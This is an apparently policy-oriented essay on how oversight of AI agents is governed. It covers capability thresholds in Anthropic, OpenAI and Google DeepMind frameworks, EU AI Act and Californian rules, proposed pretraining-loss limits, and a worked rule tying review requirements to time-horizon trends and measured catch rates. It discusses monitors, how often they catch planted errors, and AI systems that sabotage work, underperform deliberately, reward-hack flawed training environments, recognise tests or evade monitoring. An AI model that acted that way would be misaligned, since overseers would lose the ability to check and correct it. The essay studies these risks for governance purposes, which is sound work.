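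Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers in that position catch what an automated check misses. Researchers could start with the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through in the August study. They could show these to rested specialists who had few other decisions to make, mixed with enough harmless commands that the specialists couldn't do well just by being suspicious. If the specialists caught half of the dangerous commands, the combined catch rate would be about 94%, and expert review would be worth paying for where the stakes are high. If they caught 5%, as the testers did, the company would do better to restrict what the agent can access.

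## What do company frameworks and laws require now?

Companies largely decide for themselves how closely people watch an agent's routine work. Their published safety frameworks mainly cover when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Laws add other duties, which in the European Union will include assigning a competent human overseer to certain AI systems.

### How a capability threshold works

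Safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer says it will strengthen its safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how the leading developers in this industry body test whether models have reached them.

The developer starts by asking experts how a disaster might happen and which model ability would make it much more likely. Developers often choose the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The simplest tests compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, testing can stop there. Otherwise, the developer can test for a skill that experts think holds most attackers back, such as laboratory work. In the most demanding tests, novices carry out a simulated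 version of the task with or without the model's help, and the developer compares the two groups' success rates.

If the model has the ability, the developer must add safeguards. Some frameworks list the safeguards in advance, while others call for a second assessment of how much risk remains after they are added.

Most thresholds describe an ability in words, so someone has to decide whether a test score demonstrates that ability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model could run online influence campaigns. A version of the model without the usual refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its harmful manipulation thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both criticisms of the test are fair, but they don't settle whether the model has the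 ability.

Developers also have to retest as models improve. Anthropic used to do so every three months, but found that the deadline favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In its current policy, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between.

### What crossing a threshold changes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and crossing them mainly leads to safeguards against misuse, such as software that blocks dangerous requests. The other two affect how people oversee the AI itself.

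One threshold in Anthropic's framework covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Whether a model meets this threshold depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities, propensities and monitoring in its Risk Reports. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not commit such sabotage. The argument can combine code review and limits on access, monitoring, tests showing that models can't sabotage work unnoticed, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive. As models become more capable, it gets harder to argue that they can't sabotage work unnoticed, so developers have to rely more on monitoring and on evidence about propensity.

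Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The safeguards include automated monitoring after the fact, reviews of code changes, and software that blocks some actions as they happen.

The last threshold concerns AI that automates research and development (R&D), and for now Anthropic tests for it only in AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if progress in AI capabilities doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a major reason.

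After that, Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles. Crossing the threshold therefore increases oversight, but most of the monitoring would be automated.

People have a larger role in judging the evidence. If Anthropic redacts a Risk Report on a model past this threshold so heavily that outsiders can't assess its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

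Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

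That is a reasonable concern, but outsiders now have much less to hold the company to. Anthropic still promises to delay if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Neither condition is likely to be met while several companies release similar models every few months.

A promised safeguard can also fail unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

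### Thresholds based on a trend

Anthropic now relies on the pace of progress partly because its tests of individual models are no longer conclusive. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. By August, its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated.

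To measure the pace, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and, like Ho and colleagues, compares the slopes of two connected lines. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model where the trend bends | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
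| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With a threshold of two, the choice of where the trend line changes slope can determine whether the pace counts as having doubled. The third ratio is the least reliable, because so little time passed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

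A doubled pace of progress crosses Anthropic's threshold only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic measures that increase against the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. For Mythos Preview, it attributed the faster progress to human research.

The policy defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

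In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely keeps progress from slowing down. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, and AI brought it back to normal, AI would be responsible for half of the progress, but the measured pace would not have changed. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress may not accelerate. But people find research harder to follow when AI does more of it, even if progress is no faster. A threshold meant to protect human oversight would also need to measure how much of the work people still understand.

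#### Meeting the threshold by forecast

The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. In November, Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

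On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about where the company's research is going and the second is about a single model.

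A forecast makes sense here because a benchmark trend shows acceleration only after the faster research has happened, so a company that waits for the trend may add its safeguards too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously missed such an acceleration.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. The company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also kept METR from publishing material that included the company's forecasts for future models, saying that publication could help other developers speed up. Anthropic says it is still working out what meeting the threshold implies.

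### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones could create new routes.

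The levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has a separate group for abilities that would help a model escape oversight, such as deliberately underperforming on tests or undermining safeguards, and is still learning how to assess them.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the required oversight depends on the risk category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, a High rating in cybersecurity probably requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. This seems the wrong way round, since a model that speeds up AI research would be doing much of the company's most sensitive work. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Crossing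 a threshold therefore brings senior people into decisions about a model, but it doesn't determine how many of an agent's actions somebody must review.

OpenAI had to apply its Critical level in August 2026, when, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This standard is cautious because uncertainty is enough to trigger safeguards, but the forum post notes that the 2025 framework had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6 Astra on its own staff's work, so such a warning does not necessarily delay a release for long.

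The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes thresholds, called critical capability levels, for a model's ability to undermine human control. At the first level, Google DeepMind suggests using software to monitor the model's written reasoning. At the second, the model could reason in ways that such a monitor can't follow, and the company was still researching how to respond. This threshold is directly linked to the failure of a form of oversight, so it is more useful for judging the need for human oversight than a general measure of ability.

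All three companies have thresholds for AI research based on a level of ability and on a rate of progress:

| Developer | Level of ability | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Twice the earlier pace |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A research agent better than human scientists | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
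| Google DeepMind | Could automate any Google team that works on improving AI | Substantially faster than historical rates |

A company whose progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's test and fall well short of OpenAI's, and it could dispute whether it had met Google DeepMind's. A company's statement that it has not crossed its threshold can therefore mean very different things. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its AI research levels as not reached. FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching either level by late 2027.

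### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act approaches oversight through the use of a system. It classes some uses as high-risk, including decisions about employment, credit, education and the administration of justice. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do;
- stay alert to automation bias;
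- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override that output;
- stop the system.

The Act requires these measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that suggests a credit score to a loan officer could therefore need lighter measures than an agent that refuses loans by itself. The Act doesn't list capability as a factor, although people tend to give more capable agents more autonomy. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

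Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. A bank that buys a lending agent, for example, must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The bank must also monitor the agent and suspend its use if the agent appears to create a serious risk.

Bauer stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just someone who is present. Likewise, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output.

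An employer can test this ability by planting known errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch, as in Anthropic's August study, and a regulator could ask to see the results. Bauer's doubt that a regulator can check more than whether the company appointed and trained someone is therefore too pessimistic. However, the Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the examples above, from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, is now 2 August 2028. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, time horizons will grow about 22-fold during the 16-month delay for Annex III.

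Until then, people harmed by a badly supervised system must rely mostly on contracts and general liability law. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules. These rules make companies disclose evidence. They also let courts presume in some cases that a product was defective, including when its technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove.

### Rules for the most capable models

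The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, and a 2025 code of practice gives their developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers that sign it must define risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, and say what safeguards each tier needs. Loss of human control is one of the risks they must assess.

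Under the code, developers should also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their assumptions. Forecasts like those in the earlier sections therefore already have a regulatory use, though mainly for planning.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. The law gives promises in a framework some legal force, but the company still writes them and can change them if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with such laws, so SB 53 doesn't necessarily bind it to everything in its Responsible Scaling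 Policy.

SB 53 addresses oversight most directly in its rules on AI that companies use internally, which require a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. These include cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a company that takes months to notice an incident, as OpenAI sometimes did this year, could still meet the deadline.

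Both rules use training compute to decide which models or companies they cover. A compute threshold is easy to write into law, but better algorithms let developers build more capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

The main federal instrument in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

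The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards are ready. Audits could improve oversight a lot if the standards require companies to show how often their monitoring catches planted or known misbehaviour. If companies only have to show that they have a monitoring policy, audits will have the weakness that Bauer sees in Article 14.

The United States and China have also made statements about human control, but with few details. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's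 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day could also count as "involved", so even a written agreement would need to specify what the human must be able to do.

### What falls between the rules

The EU's oversight duty mostly follows the use of a system, while company thresholds mostly follow what a model can do. Three cases show what each approach misses:

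| Case | Does Article 14 require a human overseer? | Do company thresholds add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| A weak model that ranks job applicants | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| A strong agent that manages a shop's database | No | Against misuse of the model, but not for the shop's oversight |
| Agents that do AI research inside a developer | No | Yes, if they cross the threshold |

Company thresholds address catastrophes, so they don't protect a job applicant whom a mediocre model rejects unfairly. The EU's list of uses includes hiring but leaves out most office and software work, where general-purpose agents are spreading fastest. An agent that deletes a shop's customer records could ruin the business without reaching any threshold or coming under Article 14.

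The contrast is only partial, because Anthropic's sabotage threshold takes account of how much people rely on a model and what it can access, and the EU's code of practice takes account of capability. But neither requires the shop's owner to appoint a competent overseer.

### Whether good results can relax oversight

Under company frameworks, a low score on a dangerous ability is the clearest way for a model to avoid extra safeguards. Doing ordinary work more reliably doesn't count towards this. Evidence of good behaviour can count, since Anthropic lets developers argue that sabotage is unlikely by combining evidence of how a model tends to behave with monitoring and restrictions. Good results could then justify somewhat less monitoring, provided the models weren't behaving well because they recognised the tests.

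The AI Act requires oversight to match the risk, so a provider with strong evidence that a system's errors are few and minor could argue for checking a sample of decisions instead of every one. Somebody would still need to be able to override the system. The Commission can also remove a category of use from the high-risk list if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it wouldn't reduce overall protection. Accuracy alone isn't enough to take an individual system off the list.

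Companies have already relaxed oversight of everyday agents through product design. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users, and none of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy concerns approval prompts. A competitor could make the same change with a much worse automated check, and neither Article 14 nor the three company frameworks sets a minimum catch rate for it.

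## How could oversight requirements be set from a trend?

Most existing rules take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability or someone uses it for a listed purpose. But training reviewers and testing monitoring software takes time, and models improve in the meantime. If capability follows a trend, a rule could require a company to start this work before it has a model that needs this oversight.

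AI companies already discuss trend-based rules, mostly as a way to slow development. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for this in a September 2026 essay. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have also asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

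### A limit on pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a number on which to base such a rule. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. To measure it, a developer takes text the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the loss over N tokens is

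L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so it is the same measure on another scale. OpenAI uses its own internal code as the test text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 (40%), and a model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

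Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of auditing models to get worse and models to recognise tests more often. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His one example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow the first. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

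Under this proposal, oversight would have to be in place before capability could increase. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported it, and on 30 November he and Greg Brockman called for limits that evolve over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a company would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each limit. But The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay names no outside body to check compliance. OpenAI staff have said that Pachocki was not making a specific proposal, so the details may change.

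One advantage of loss over the compute thresholds in EU and Californian law is that it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. It has also stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

The trend in loss is hard to project, however. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A company that used the old rate to schedule a better monitor for that point would have it ready more than two years late.

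Part of this acceleration could come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects it does and that OpenAI admits it has little test text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

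The first is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compares OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal capability index. Two Chinese reports, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and one by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, give the figures, and Epoch AI has similar scores on its public index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
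|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This objection is strong, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic's private index. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while their Epoch AI score rose from 126 to 153. A rule based on loss alone would have missed almost all of that progress.

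Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but might miss subtler ones.

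Companies can also get different numbers without cheating, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first splits the file into 250 tokens and the second into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.63. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models would be at this disadvantage, since they use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens gives both models the same score, 0.2. The companies would also need a shared test text, because each now uses its own code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily provide one.

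The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. During reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever earns a reward, including cheating if a practice environment has a flaw. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and that there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

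Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, so capability could jump if the limit ended or a company broke it. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could improve an imperfect standard over time. That seems right for a first step. But they also think it plausible that further training could already turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, the limit would come too late to prevent the danger that worries them most.

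Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most useful of these for deciding on oversight because it directly affects whether a safeguard still works.

Some researchers would rather limit how companies use their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log its computing jobs and publish the share that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen argue that companies could cheat the basic version, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Such a limit would also restrain reinforcement learning, but a company could meet the target and still supervise its agents badly.

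### Measuring the oversight itself

Pachocki's limits depend on a milestone in monitoring, so someone has to measure how well the monitoring works. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements and published the company's own figures for them. The measurements cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems, and how it divides its computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the Korean summary.

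Anthropic chose the measures and collected the data itself. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. In its October assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's own findings depended on that evidence. A rule that relies on outside evaluators should guarantee them at least this right.

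Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a more general framework. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it by making fewer errors and helping with the checking. A company may also have enough reviewers and software but not use them, because of cost or neglect. Of the 14 metrics they propose, these six bear most directly on oversight:

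| Metric | What the company records | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Which actions agents may take with and without human approval | Lower |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI is involved in choices such as what to train or release | Lower |
| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend on oversight | Lower |
| Subversion incidents | How often, and how seriously, AI tries to undermine real research | Medium |
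| Red-team tests | What share of deliberate sabotage the oversight system catches | High |
| Retrospectives | What share of AI-produced work has defects, at each level of oversight | High |

The metrics that are easier to collect mostly measure effort or exposure. An hour of review may catch every error or none, so a rule based on hours could reward a company for spending time on reviews that catch few errors. The last two metrics are harder to collect but show whether oversight works.

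Red-team tests and retrospectives both need careful interpretation. In a red-team test, the company instructs an AI system to misbehave, so the result doesn't show whether the system would misbehave unprompted. Retrospectives can mislead if a company gives its riskiest work the most review, because that work could have more defects than the rest even if the review helped. To avoid this, the company could choose at random which of several similar jobs get full review.

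Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. For example, it would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work had more defects. They also suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, since companies may not want to publish them.

### An illustrative rule

A rule can combine a capability trend with a measure of how well oversight works. The rule below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented except the doubling time. It is for a software company that uses an agent on live systems and has an engineer review each finished job. The company tests its engineers by planting errors. They catch at least half of the planted errors in jobs of up to 40 hours, but less than half in longer jobs.

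| Part of the rule | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The agent's 80% time horizon on a random sample of the company's own jobs, timed with its own staff |
| Threshold | 40 hours, the longest job for which the present review works |
| Safety margin | A factor of two, so the new oversight must be ready by 20 hours |
| Lead time | Six months to build and test the new oversight |
| Trigger to tighten | A horizon of 6.3 hours, or a catch rate below half at any time |
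| Evidence needed to relax | 6,000 reviewed jobs of one kind with no harmful error found, then a trial of lighter review |
| Review date | Every six months, and before the company adopts a new model |

The threshold depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. If the company finds a way to review 80-hour jobs equally well, the threshold rises to 80 hours. The horizon at which the company must start work is

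trigger = threshold / (margin × 2^(lead time / doubling time))

At Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows 3.2-fold in six months, so the trigger is 40 / (2 × 3.2), or about 6.3 hours. If the trend holds, the horizon reaches 20 hours just as the new oversight is due, and 40 hours 3.6 months later. If the oversight isn't ready, the company doesn't give the agent any job longer than 20 hours. This applies Pachocki's idea on a small scale, since longer jobs have to wait until the oversight is ready.

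The doubling time comes from METR's tests, and horizons on the company's own jobs may grow more slowly. After a few quarters, the company could instead use the growth rate measured on its own jobs.

### Why lead time matters

The trigger changes a lot with the time the new oversight takes to build:

| Lead time | Trigger at a 3.6-month doubling time | Trigger at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
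| None | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 months | 11 hours | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 6.3 hours | 11 hours |
| 12 months | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 16 months | 55 minutes | 4 hours |

The last row uses the EU's 16-month delay, which is about 4.4 doublings at the faster rate. At that rate, if agents could do one-hour jobs when the delay began, they could do 22-hour jobs by its end, or five-hour jobs on the older seven-month trend. The need for oversight doesn't necessarily grow 22-fold as a result, but lawmakers can't sensibly expect a fixed horizon to suit the models in use when the law applies. They could instead write the formula into the law and let a regulator update the doubling time and threshold.

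Shortening the lead time may be easier than improving the forecast. A company that can switch on a tested monitor within a month needs much less warning than one that still has to design it. Companies could therefore build and test stronger oversight in advance, and use it only once the trigger is met.

### Should forecasts only ever tighten oversight?

Under this rule, a trend can tighten oversight, but only evidence from actual work can relax it. The main argument for this asymmetry is that too little oversight can cost far more than too much. Suppose six months of unnecessary extra oversight costs $50,000, while a failure to tighten when it was needed costs $1 million. Tightening then pays if there is more than a 5% chance that the company needs it. A forecast that is right four times out of five is easily good enough to justify tightening. If the same forecast predicts that lighter oversight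 will be safe, there is still a 20% chance that it won't be, which is far too high.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) make a similar choice in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when they define which uses of computing power a slowdown should restrict. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI.

Capability forecasts are also the wrong kind of evidence for relaxing oversight, because they give little information about how often an agent will break a rule or how much damage its remaining mistakes will do. Companies save money when they relax oversight, so they have a reason to prefer optimistic forecasts, which outsiders can rarely check.

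The asymmetry makes sense only where a mistake costs much more than the oversight. If a job's worst error costs $100 and its review costs $200, a forecast should be enough to end the review.

False alarms could also build up. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations had a false-alarm rate of 38%. If a company ran four independent checks a year with that error rate, it would have an 85% chance of at least one false alarm. If each alarm added permanent oversight, the company would end up with unnecessary layers of review. Oversight added only because of a forecast should therefore expire at the next review date unless new measurements support it.

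More fundamentally, the company may never get the evidence it needs to relax review. It can't learn from fully reviewed work how an agent behaves under lighter review, especially if the agent can tell which kind of review it is under. The rule therefore includes a trial. After 6,000 reviewed jobs with no harmful error found, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, assuming reviewers catch half of all errors. It would then randomly assign some jobs of that kind to lighter review and check all of them thoroughly later.

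An agent that does 100,000 short jobs a year would complete the first stage in about three weeks, but one that does 1,000 long jobs a year would need six years. Its developer would replace the model long before then. Companies could pool their records, but this rule would let them relax oversight mainly for short, frequent jobs. For long jobs, limiting the damage an agent can do would be more practical.

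The asymmetry would also do harm if it protected human involvement for its own sake. In Anthropic's August study, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. A rule requiring months of deployment evidence before that check could replace approval prompts would have kept the worse safeguard in place. A company should be able to reduce the hours people spend on review as soon as a controlled test shows the new arrangement catches at least as many errors. The slower process should apply only when the company wants to reduce protection.

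With these changes, the asymmetry is worth keeping for high-stakes work. An unnecessary precaution would give a company at most six months of extra review, but harm that occurs before a late precaution is in place may be impossible to undo.

### What could go wrong with the rule?

If a lower score means less required oversight, a company saves money when its agent scores low. It could test the agent on unusually hard jobs, give it poor instructions, or train it to fail. An outsider should therefore choose the test jobs and try to get the agent's best performance. The rule should also use at least one other indicator, such as the length of the jobs employees actually give the agent, and base the oversight requirement on whichever is higher. If staff routinely give the agent 30-hour jobs, a measured horizon of five hours is probably too low. These checks cost money, so a regulator might require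 them only of large companies and AI developers.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a test can stop working before the agent reaches the threshold. An early trigger helps because the company only needs to measure a horizon of 6.3 hours to start work, which is much easier than measuring one of 40 hours. The company also needs to have harder jobs ready before the old ones saturate, and should run both sets on the same models so that it can compare the results. If the test can no longer rule out that the agent has passed the threshold, the company should act as if the agent has passed it. OpenAI took this approach with its Critical level for cyber capabilities.

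Forecasts can also miss a jump. The rule's margin is large enough only if the doubling time stays above about 2.3 months. If it fell to 1.8 months just after the trigger, the horizon would pass 40 hours in less than five months, before the new oversight was ready. Jumps of this size may already have happened. The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a lead of about six months over the trend. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a six-month lead makes the horizon 3.2 times as long as the trend predicts. To allow for that, the company would have to raise its margin from 2 to 3.2, which would lower the trigger from 6.3 hours to 4.

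A larger margin still can't guarantee enough warning, so the company should test each new model before giving it the old one's permissions. AI developers have to run these tests before they use a model internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, one of them much more capable than Anthropic's best public model. A rule that took effect on release would not cover the months when such a model might already be writing code inside the company.

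Finally, strict rules can produce reviewers in name only. Suppose the company reaches its trigger and requires a second engineer to approve every job. If both engineers are overloaded, the second may approve whatever the first did. The company would then double its review hours on paper but catch hardly any more errors. The rule should therefore set a minimum catch rate and a limit on false alarms, and the company should test the catch rate by planting errors. The rule should let the company choose between people, software and tighter limits on access. If no arrangement reaches the required rate, the company should give the agent shorter jobs until one does.
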